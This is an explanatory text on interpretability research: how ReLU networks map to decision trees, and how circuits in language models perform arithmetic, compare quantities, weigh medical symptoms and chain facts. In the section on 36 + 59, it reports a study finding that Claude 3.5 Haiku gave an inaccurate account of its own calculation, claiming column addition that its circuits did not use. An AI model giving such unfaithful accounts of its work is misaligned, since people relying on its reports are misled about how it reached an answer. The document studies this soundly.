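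The evidence for superposition is less direct in full-sized models than in toy models. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far their results would carry over. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of later work, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knows a trained network's features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. The usual tests of these estimates can mislead. On several of them, a popular method scored nearly as well with feature directions that had barely moved from their random starting points as it did when fully trained. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, since they also appear when features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with individual neurons.

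Either way, a decision tree is easier to update than a language model. If ACOG moved its platelet cutoff from 100,000 to 120,000, an editor could update the tree by changing one number. There is no reason to expect a language model to store the old cutoff in any single weight. Further training on the new guideline would slightly change many weights, and each change would also affect answers to questions unrelated to platelets.

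## Whether a neural network can be rewritten as a decision tree

Programmers sometimes say that a neural network is "just a lot of if statements", and a precise version of this is true for many networks. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, argued that any network whose activation functions are piecewise linear (made of straight segments) has a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. The equivalence holds, but it doesn't imply, as he concluded, that networks are "interpretable by design" and that it is obsolete to think of them as black boxes. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to the transformers behind language models.

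### A ReLU unit as a test

ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is piecewise linear. A unit that uses it outputs zero below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so each unit sorts inputs into two groups, "off" and "on". Take a network with one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

Two units have four on-off patterns:

| ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 3) | Inputs | f(x) |
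|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x at most 1 | 0 |
| on | off | x above 1, at most 3 | x − 1 |
| on | on | x above 3 | (x − 1) − (x − 3) = 2 |
| off | on | none | – |

The last pattern can't occur, because no number is both at most 1 and above 3. The other three become the leaves of a tree with two tests. The first test checks whether x is above 1. If not, the answer is 0. If so, the second test checks whether x is above 3. If not, the answer is x − 1, and if so, it is 2. For x = 2.5, the network and the tree both give 1.5.

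Unlike the preeclampsia tree, this tree has a formula in its middle leaf. A tree with a single number at each leaf could only approximate the slope between 1 and 3, and it would need ten leaves to stay within 0.1 of the network everywhere.

### Deeper layers and more inputs

Adding a second layer with one unit, ReLU(f(x) − 1), enlarges the tree. The new unit is on when f(x) is above 1. If x is at most 1, f(x) is 0 and the unit is off. If x is above 3, f(x) is 2 and the unit is on. The tree needs another test, "is x above 2?", only on the middle branch, where f(x) is x − 1. The enlarged tree has three tests and four leaves, although three units could in principle have eight on-off patterns.

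The same procedure works for larger networks. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, represent each layer's on-off pattern as a matrix A, which for ReLU has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Leaving out the constant terms, a network with one hidden layer then computes

y = W₂ A W₁ x,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the learned weights. Once the pattern is fixed, the three matrices multiply into one, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A different pattern gives a different A and therefore different weights. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, one in which information flows only from input to output, has a tree of this kind that matches it on every possible input.

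With several inputs, the tests are harder to read. A unit might be on when 0.02 times the upper blood pressure, minus 0.01 times the platelet count in thousands, is above 2. The woman from the earlier example, with a pressure of 150 and a count of 90, would score 2.1 and pass. A lower pressure could cancel out a lower platelet count, which can't happen in a tree that tests one measurement at a time. Researchers call trees with these tests "oblique" or "multivariate".

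### How large the tree becomes

In the full tree, each hidden unit adds a level, and each level doubles the number of branches. As Aytekin notes, a first layer of 64 units already allows 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Monke and colleagues avoid most of this growth with an algorithm called RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), which builds only the branches that cases in the dataset actually reach. They converted networks trained on nine datasets, and each tree scored the same as its network. Four of the results show the range:

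| Task | Units in the hidden layers | Score of both network and tree | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a number | 8 and 4 | squared error of 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 39 |
| Wine quality | 8 and 4 | 92% correct | 68 |
| Acceptability of cars | 8 and 4 | 94% correct | 398 |
| Type of forest cover | 64 and 32 | 88% correct | 7,638,684 |

Even the smallest tree is larger than its task requires. Computing an absolute value takes one test, "is x below zero?", and two leaves. The converted tree has 39 nodes because it reproduces the network's units, including any redundant ones.

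The forest network is tiny compared with language models, but its tree has more than seven million nodes. The dataset describes 581,012 patches of land, so the tree has about 13 nodes per patch. Without pruning, the network's 96 hidden units would allow 2⁹⁶ leaves, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

RENTT's pruned trees have "identical performance" to their networks on the training and test data used to build them, but a new case can produce an on-off pattern that none of those data produced. The pruned tree then has no path for that case, and the program has to go back to the original network to add one. Removing only the patterns that no input could produce would keep the tree exact for every input, but it would take much more time and memory.

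The number of possible patterns depends heavily on the number of inputs. With one input, a layer of 64 units sets at most 64 thresholds along a line, dividing it into at most 65 intervals. With two inputs, the units divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more inputs, all 2⁶⁴ patterns can occur.

Exact conversion can therefore be practical for systems with few inputs. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that converted small networks that steer a simulated car up a hill or balance a pole on a cart. The algorithm leaves out redundant branches, and the size of its trees grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. For the car, formally checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network, and for the pole it was twice as fast. A feed-forward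 layer in a language model, by contrast, takes in a vector with thousands of entries.

### From a tree back to a network

Converting a decision tree into a neural network is much more efficient. The construction by Biau and colleagues described earlier needs only one unit per test and one per leaf, but its units use an abrupt threshold, which a ReLU network doesn't have. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact version that needs only ReLU and a final step that picks the largest output.

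The network represents each test as a number z that is positive if the case passes and negative if it fails, and feeds z to two units, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). One of these outputs is positive and the other is zero. Each leaf's total is the sum of all the units' outputs except those that contradict the leaf's path, and the network selects the leaf with the largest total.

The tree with the tests "above 1" and "above 3" shows why this works. For x = 2, the first test has z = 1, so its two units give 1 and 0. The second has z = −1, so its units give 0 and 1. The middle leaf requires a pass on the first test and a fail on the second, so its total is 1 + 1 = 2. The leaf for x at most 1 omits the unit for passing the first test and gets 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The leaf for x above 3 omits both "fail" units and gets 1 + 0 = 1. The middle leaf is correct and has the highest total. A wrong leaf always has a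 lower total because it omits at least one positive unit that the correct leaf includes.

This network has exactly as many adjustable weights as the tree's tests have coefficients. Converting a tree to a network therefore adds little to its size, while converting a network to a tree can make it enormously larger. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. The network is smaller because it stores each unit once and uses it for every input, whereas a tree needs a separate copy of the corresponding test on every branch where it matters.

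A neural network built from a decision tree can stop working like one after it is modified. Biau and colleagues replaced the abrupt thresholds in their converted trees with smooth curves, then trained the networks further by gradient descent. These networks beat the original random forests in most of their comparisons. The networks no longer put each case in exactly one leaf, because a case near a threshold could partly activate several.

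### What changes in a transformer

A feed-forward layer that uses ReLU is piecewise linear, so the tree construction applies to it. The construction does not apply to attention, even without softmax, because an attention layer computes queries, keys and values from the same input and multiplies them together. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) shows that replacing the softmax with ReLU makes attention piecewise cubic. In the simplest case, with one token and with query, key and value all equal to x, the output is x × ReLU(x × x), or x³.

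One could still write such a layer as a tree, but the tree's tests would involve products of inputs and its leaves would hold cubic formulas. Stacking layers raises the degree of these formulas, since feeding one cubic into another gives a formula of degree nine. After 12 layers the degree could reach 3¹², or 531,441.

Most real transformers use softmax, which has no straight or cubic segments. Its weights change smoothly with the scores, as in the earlier attention example, so a tree has no threshold to test. The smooth activation functions in many current models aren't piecewise linear either, and neither are the normalisation steps, which divide each vector by a quantity that depends on the input. Aytekin acknowledges that an exact tree for a smooth activation function would have to be infinitely wide.

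A tree can approximate a smooth curve with short straight segments, but the tree can become very large. Monke and colleagues show that the number of branches per test grows with the number of segments. ReLU has two segments, so a network of 12 hidden units has at most 2¹² = 4,096 activation patterns. With ten segments per unit, the same network could have up to 10¹², or a trillion.

Another approach doesn't build a tree, but still finds the formula that would sit at a leaf. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, ran models with up to 70 billion weights on a prompt and treated the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of each activation function as constants. This reduces the model to a weighted sum of the input vectors. At full numerical precision, this sum reproduced the model's output vector to about one part in a million.

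The activation function Swish, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, illustrates this method and its limit. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, and freezing it there gives the formula 0.88x. The formula is exact at x = 2, but at x = 1 it gives 0.88 when the true value is 0.73. A leaf of a ReLU tree covers a whole region of inputs, whereas Golden's formula holds only for the prompt that produced it, so the program must compute a new one for every other prompt.

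The formulas still carry some information. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a small Llama model predicted "most". Golden found that a few directions dominated the formula, matching words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and candidates such as "most" and "one" on the output side. However, the method treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show what the model did with "Marin" once attention had selected it, but not what would have made attention select another word.

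### Branching between experts

Mixture-of-experts models, described in the previous section, branch more literally than a ReLU network does. The program never runs the experts that the router doesn't select, whereas it has to do a ReLU unit's multiplications to determine whether the unit is off.

A toy layer whose router picks one of two experts is an ordinary decision tree. Suppose the router gives the first expert a score of x and the second a score of 2, so it picks the first if x is above 2 and the second otherwise. The first expert computes 3x and the second computes x + 1. The layer adds the chosen expert's result to its input, so it outputs 4x if x is above 2 and 2x + 1 otherwise. The output jumps from 5 to 8 as x passes 2. A ReLU network can't jump like this, because its straight segments always meet at the thresholds.

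Models in practical use reduce the jump by blending several experts. The possible combinations of experts multiply from layer to layer, so just two of Qwen3's layers allow about 2 × 10²⁴. Most such layers choose experts by comparing learned weighted sums of the numbers in the token's vector, and training does not require those sums to correspond to a condition a person could put into words.

### What an equivalent tree explains

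Even with softmax and smooth functions, a language model has an exactly equivalent decision tree, because its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are both finite. The tree could test the first token, then the second, and so on, until it reached a leaf holding the model's next-token probabilities for that prompt. By Hydari and Iqbal's count, prompts of 20 tokens alone would need about 10⁹⁴ leaves. The same method works for any deterministic program that reads text of limited length, regardless of how the program works internally, so the existence of an equivalent tree can't show that a system reasons by if-then rules.

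The ReLU construction is more informative than this lookup tree because each of its tests corresponds to a real unit in the network. For this reason, Monke and colleagues say their trees share the network's "inner" logic, and Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, expect trees derived in a broadly similar way to make networks transparent. They are right that the on-off pattern describes the network itself, not just its answers.

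The network does not determine the order of the tests in the tree. The tree for f(x) first tests whether x is above 1, but a tree that first tests whether x is above 3 gives the same outputs with the same number of leaves. The network computes both units at once, so it follows neither sequence. For a layer of 64 units, there are 64 × 63 × 62 × … × 1 possible orders.

A tree converted from a neural network can also be hard to read. A path through the forest tree can involve up to 96 tests, each a weighted sum of up to 54 measurements, so following the classification of a single patch of land might require reading more than 5,000 coefficients. By contrast, a doctor can check the preeclampsia tree because it has only five tests, and each concerns something she can measure.

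Monke and colleagues call their trees "too complex to understand". They explain a result using the formula at the leaf rather than the path to it. They multiply each weight in the formula by the corresponding measurement, which shows how much that measurement raised or lowered the result. The most usable explanation they get from the tree is a list of graded contributions to a sum.

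## How a model adds numbers and weighs symptoms in a single pass

An exact formula for a network's output doesn't show which parts of the network matter for a task or what those parts respond to. Researchers investigate this by changing a model's activations and checking how that affects its answer. Arithmetic suits this work because answers are easy to check and a program can test the model on every pair of small numbers.

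### How researchers find and test a circuit

A circuit is the set of connected components (attention heads, feed-forward layers or single neurons) that contributes most to a model's performance on a given task. Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes the method for newcomers.

Suppose a researcher is studying how a model answers "226 − 68 =". She first runs the model on a contrasting prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saves all its activations. Then she runs it on "226 − 68 =" but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the probability of 158 falls, or the probability of 38 rises, the component carries information that the answer depends on. If neither probability changes, the component doesn't matter for this contrast, however active it was. She repeats this for every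 component and averages the results over many pairs of prompts.

A related intervention, ablation, removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Researchers use it to test whether a proposed circuit is faithful, meaning that it can do the task without the rest of the model. They leave the circuit alone, replace everything else with averages, and calculate

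faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing).

Each term is a score for the correct answer, such as its logit divided by the highest logit. If the whole model scores 1, the circuit alone scores 0.9, and the model with every component averaged out scores 0.2, the faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.88.

Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that read a quantity, such as the sum of two numbers, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Patching and ablation can show whether it does.

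The result of patching depends on which prompts are contrasted. The prompts "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" differ in both numbers and operation, while contrasting "226 − 68 =" with "226 + 68 =" would single out the components that distinguish minus from plus. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that circuits can also depend strongly on the dataset and the scoring method, so high faithfulness in one setting doesn't establish a general mechanism. Patching every connection separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that these estimates vary widely from one input to another.

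### A bag of heuristics for 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the circuit that Llama 3 8B uses for basic arithmetic. They wanted to know whether the model had memorised answers or learned a general method, such as column addition. Each prompt had two numbers and one of the four basic operations. The numbers and answers were between 0 and 1,000 so that each was a single token.

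Patching showed that only a few attention heads mattered. Each copied information about one of the numbers or the operation to the last position, the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then raised the logit of the correct answer at that position. A probe could read the answer accurately only there, and only from layer 16 onwards. The whole circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

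Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Many responded to a pattern a person could recognise. One neuron in layer 24 was highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to just one of the two numbers, for example when it was even. They often passed this information to later layers instead of directly raising the logit of an answer.

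Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics because each one points towards the right answer without fully computing it. As an invented example of how they can combine, suppose four neurons respond to "226 − 68 =", and each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its pattern. The patterns are "between 150 and 180", "between 140 and 160", "even" and "ends in 8". Only 158 fits all four, so it gets the highest total, 4, even though none of the neurons has calculated it. The numbers 156 and 168 each get 3, and 157 gets 2.

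To find out how many real neurons worked like this, the researchers took the 3,200 most important ones for each operation. They compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that a proposed heuristic would predict, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. By this test, 91% of the neurons matched at least one heuristic. The researchers had drawn up the heuristics themselves after looking at activation patterns, so the 91% depends partly on which patterns people find natural.

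They then removed one type of heuristic at a time by setting its neurons to zero. On prompts that the heuristic applied to, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it generally fell less on other prompts. Deleting a test from a decision tree would affect every case that reaches it, but here most answers stayed correct because other heuristics still supported them. Some neurons also failed to respond to prompts that fitted their pattern, so removing them changed nothing for those prompts. Removing neurons from several heuristics that all applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

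The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On the wrong ones, the heuristic neurons together added less to the correct answer's logit, even though there were more of these neurons on average. This is evidence against the explanation that the model makes mistakes because too few heuristics apply to some prompts.

In the invented example, if the neuron for numbers ending in 8 responded at only 0.3 of its usual strength, 158 would get 3.3 and 156 would still get 3. All four heuristics would still apply, but a small contribution from elsewhere in the network could put 156 ahead. In the real model, total support differed only slightly between prompts it answered correctly and those it got wrong, so this difference probably explains only part of the errors.

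Training seems to build this mechanism gradually. The developers of Pythia-6.9B released copies of the model from many stages of training. In the earliest copy that was any good at arithmetic, the heuristics already accounted for most of it. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They caution that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently, since column addition requires handling the digits separately.

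### Two paths to 36 + 59

Anthropic's researchers used a different method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, computes a sum. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained the substitute mentioned earlier, which replaces the model's feed-forward neurons with features that are easier to label. For each prompt, they graphed which features raise or lower others and removed the connections that contribute little. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by changing the corresponding activations in the original model, usually by reversing a feature's sign.

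For "36 + 59", the graph had two main paths that ran in parallel:

- The approximate path started from features for the rough size of each number. These activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit path started from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. These activated a feature for adding a 6 to a 9, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

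The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model's answer was 95.

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down but the approximate path continued almost unchanged. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

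The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. It is also close to an if-then rule: if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the answer ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues show why a network of this kind needs such entries. Suppose that a single feature could detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. A feature adds a contribution u from the first number to a contribution v from the second, and becomes active if the total is above a threshold, which we can set to zero. To detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would need

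u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0.

Adding these together and regrouping gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must therefore be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network avoids this by detecting particular combinations in one layer and grouping them by sum in a later one.

The same features turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where measurements usually lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so one that started at minute 6 should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which dates from 1995 because the first volume came out in 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. Memorised sums would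 not explain this, because the model must have worked out from the context that it should add and which numbers to add.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. A model's description of a calculation it has just done in a single pass is therefore poor evidence of how the model did it.

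Circuit tracing has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. In tests on a smaller model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easy ones. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. On each prompt, the researchers correct for the error by adding terms that nobody can interpret. Effects inside the substitute also diverge from those in the original model over several layers. Anthropic estimates that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort.

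The addition result is better supported than most, because Nikankin and colleagues found similar parts in other models by studying those models' own neurons rather than a substitute model.

### Adding months by adding numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a more unified mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. For a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months as points around a circle, so it had seemed likely that the model would instead move six places around a circle of twelve.

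The model represents each number by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of

360° × n/T,

so its position gives the remainder when n is divided by T. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To add two numbers, the model solves a small problem on each circle. Four of these problems for 6 + 8 are:

| Period of the circle | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
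|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

On the circle with period 10, for instance, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. The model works on all the circles in parallel, and 14 is the only number up to 100 that has the right remainder on every circle.

The circle with period 100 could identify 14 without the others, so it isn't obvious why the model needs the small circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where some of the researchers work, calls this an open question but suggests that large circles are imprecise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 180° apart on the circle with period 2. When the researchers silenced two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, probability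 moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which supports this explanation.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. The 28 fall into groups, one for each period. Setting them all to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting only the layer's other feed-forward neurons to zero left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

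The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from copying activations between tasks. The researchers first found the part of the activations that carried the sum. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Two month questions with the answer September could produce different numbers, 9 and 21, because the model still distinguished them at this point.

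This also helped locate some of the model's mistakes. The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. When the researchers copied the sum from questions it had answered incorrectly, this produced the correct number in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The account has gaps. The researchers could change the answer by moving numbers around the circles directly, but only when they made the signals ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the result. They studied only one model in depth, and only addition. They didn't investigate how the model gets from 14 to February.

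### Is it a heuristic or an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers for arithmetic. The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B looks more like an algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the wider literature as similarly divided, with no unified account yet.

The module can reasonably be called a collection of heuristics. Its neurons resemble those in the earlier study. For example, one neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. No single neuron computes the sum, and the answer depends on their combined contributions. The module also has a limited range. When the researchers copied a sum of 14 into an addition prompt, the model sometimes answered 114, possibly because questions about months never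 require the hundreds digit. An algorithm such as column addition works for numbers of any length and would not fail on some pairs of three-digit numbers while succeeding on similar ones.

On the other hand, a method can be an algorithm without being the one taught in schools. Computing with remainders is an established technique, and adding angles gives the right remainder for every pair of numbers, including pairs that never appeared in training. The module's intermediate result also works the same way wherever it came from, which is hard to explain if the module is a list of separate tricks for months, weekdays, hours and sums. Word problems may work similarly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier findings that models first form an abstract representation of the operation a story calls for and then carry it out.

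The two descriptions are largely compatible because they apply at different scales. A neuron that responds to even sums is a heuristic when considered alone, but it is also one component of a calculation with remainders. Sorting neurons one by one, as the earlier study did, could miss how a group of them adds angles. The remainder account is also incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for sums that start with particular digits, which don't correspond to positions on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues argue that subtraction, multiplication and division involve many other patterns.

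"Algorithm" seems a fair description of what the neurons do together when the model adds small numbers, if the word can include an approximate method that works only over a limited range. Whether or not we call it an algorithm, all the neurons in a layer run on every addition problem, and the answer comes from the total of their outputs rather than from a branching sequence of tests.

### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

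Comparing quantities with units is a useful test because it has a simple rule, which is to convert both to the same unit and then compare them. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families follow this rule when they answer without writing out steps.

They measured how close each comparison was with the formula

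margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the difference between the numbers is 1.96 and the difference between the units is −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The larger number points to 110 cm, and the larger unit points to 1.2 m.

The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. Imprecise conversion could also cause this, so the researchers checked which information best predicted the models' preferences. They fitted simple weighted sums to how strongly a model preferred one answer, using comparisons with margins of all sizes. Then they tested the sums on new comparisons, including close cases where one quantity was at most about 1.6 times the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base comparing metric lengths,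 the weighted sums explained these shares of the variation in the close cases:

| Information used to predict the model's preference | Share explained in close cases |
|---|---|
| The true margin | 2% |
| The exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 76% |

So in close cases, this model's preference depended mainly on two crude yes-or-no cues. Each cue works like the condition in an if-then rule, but neither settles the answer alone. The model seems to weigh them against each other, and it makes predictable errors when they conflict.

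Sasaki and colleagues also found parts of the activations that corresponded to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced them with values from other prompts. This changed the models' answers in the predicted direction more reliably than interventions based on two converted lengths, which shows that the models represent and use these differences. The evidence that the models combine them crudely comes from the fitted sums. The interventions don't show this, because the researchers made their predictions by adding the exact differences, which gives the correct comparison.

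### Competing diagnoses

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a medical case. They described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They then asked the model which one other symptom to ask her about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine, both of which are signs of preeclampsia.

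The prompt activated features for preeclampsia, although it didn't contain the word. The features for pregnancy contributed most to this activation, followed by those for high blood pressure. The abdominal pain, the headache and the liver results contributed less. At the same time, the prompt activated features for a competing explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can also cause pain in that part of the abdomen. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including the two that the model was most likely to name.

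To test this account, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for visual problems and protein in the urine became less active, and the model's most likely question changed to whether the patient had a decreased appetite. Decreased appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder disease, the alternative diagnosis that was already partly active.

In the preeclampsia tree, the same woman would pass the test for 20 weeks, but the next test requires two blood pressure readings at least four hours apart, and the prompt gives only one. She could not go any further until someone took another reading, however suggestive her other symptoms were. The tree also has no branch for gallbladder disease, so her abdominal pain could not count towards it. In the model, all the symptoms contributed in the same pass, some more than others, and supported two diagnoses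 at once. If someone removed preeclampsia from the tree, no diagnosis would be left.

The model can also activate features for diagnoses that the symptoms barely support. In a second case, a woman had a sudden severe headache, and the model correctly suggested asking about neck stiffness, a sign of bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis also became active, although there was little reason to suspect it. In a third case, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a blockage in the heart's arteries contributed to this suggestion, but they received only weak input from any of his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the suggestion depended on how well the question would distinguish between the possible diagnoses. They describe the model as using many heuristics in parallel, "some of which appear more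 clinically sound than others".

These were textbook cases, and the researchers say that one brief study doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. Some evidence suggests that models reuse the same circuits for symptoms across different tasks, as they do for sums. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found circuits in a medical model that detect a patient's symptoms whether the task is diagnosis, treatment or writing a summary.

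### Rules extracted from attention

Like Golden's formulas, circuit tracing as used in these studies takes a model's attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this by rewriting attention in GPT-2 small as explicit rules.

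They broke the output of each attention head down into features and searched for pairs of earlier and current words that activated each one. They describe three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one word follows another, with any number of words in between. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" if "If" appeared earlier.
- An absence rule suppresses a feature. The researchers illustrate this with the name of a Canadian city followed by "speaks", which should make "English" more likely, unless the city is Montreal.
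- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature responds more strongly when the word "games" has appeared several times.

Absence rules work because attention weights always add up to one. For example, a feature in the first layer responds to the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://". Per unit of attention, the researchers measured a contribution to the feature of 0.119 from "://" and −0.007 from "twitter".

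Suppose, using invented attention scores, that "://" has a score of 2 and the only other token, which contributes nothing, has a score of 0. Softmax gives "://" a weight of 0.88, so the feature receives 0.88 × 0.119, or about 0.105. If "twitter" then appears with a score of 3, the weight of "://" falls to 0.26 and "twitter" gets 0.71. The feature receives 0.26 × 0.119 − 0.71 × 0.007, or about 0.026. The result resembles an if-then rule with an exception, "if this is the end of a web address, unless it mentions Twitter", but almost all of the suppression comes from "://" losing attention.

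Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss the exception, because those texts wouldn't contain it. Such exceptions seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues' figures for the first layer range from over a quarter to over a third of features, and they found candidate exceptions for most of the features they examined across the whole model. To check that the effect was real, they added the suppressing word to texts that normally activated a first-layer feature. The feature became less active, and each additional copy of the word weakened it further.

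For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict fairly well when the feature would be active. But the test was easy, because it only measured whether the rules could distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it at all, and it ignored differences in strength. The rules also fitted less well in later layers, where a feature depends on the results of many earlier steps.

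Even if the rules were accurate, nobody could read them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers divided each head's output into up to 2,048 features. With 100 rules per feature, the full list would have about 29 million, not counting the exceptions or anything the feed-forward layers do.

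## How a model chains facts and applies logical rules in a single pass

Reasoning with rules takes more than a list of word-pair rules, however long. MYCIN could also chain its rules, and a transformer could do something similar within one forward pass, because each layer can build on the results of earlier ones. It is hard to tell whether trained models do this, because a model that gets from A to C may have worked out an intermediate step B or may have learned to associate A with C directly.

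### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Using circuit tracing, they found that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, even though the prompt doesn't mention Texas. The "Texas" features then combined with features for naming a capital to activate "Austin". A direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" ran in parallel and also contributed to the answer.

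The researchers then suppressed parts of the path in the original model. Without the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Without the capital-naming features, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features therefore act like the two conditions of a rule, "if the state is Texas and the question asks for a capital, answer Austin", and each can fail separately.

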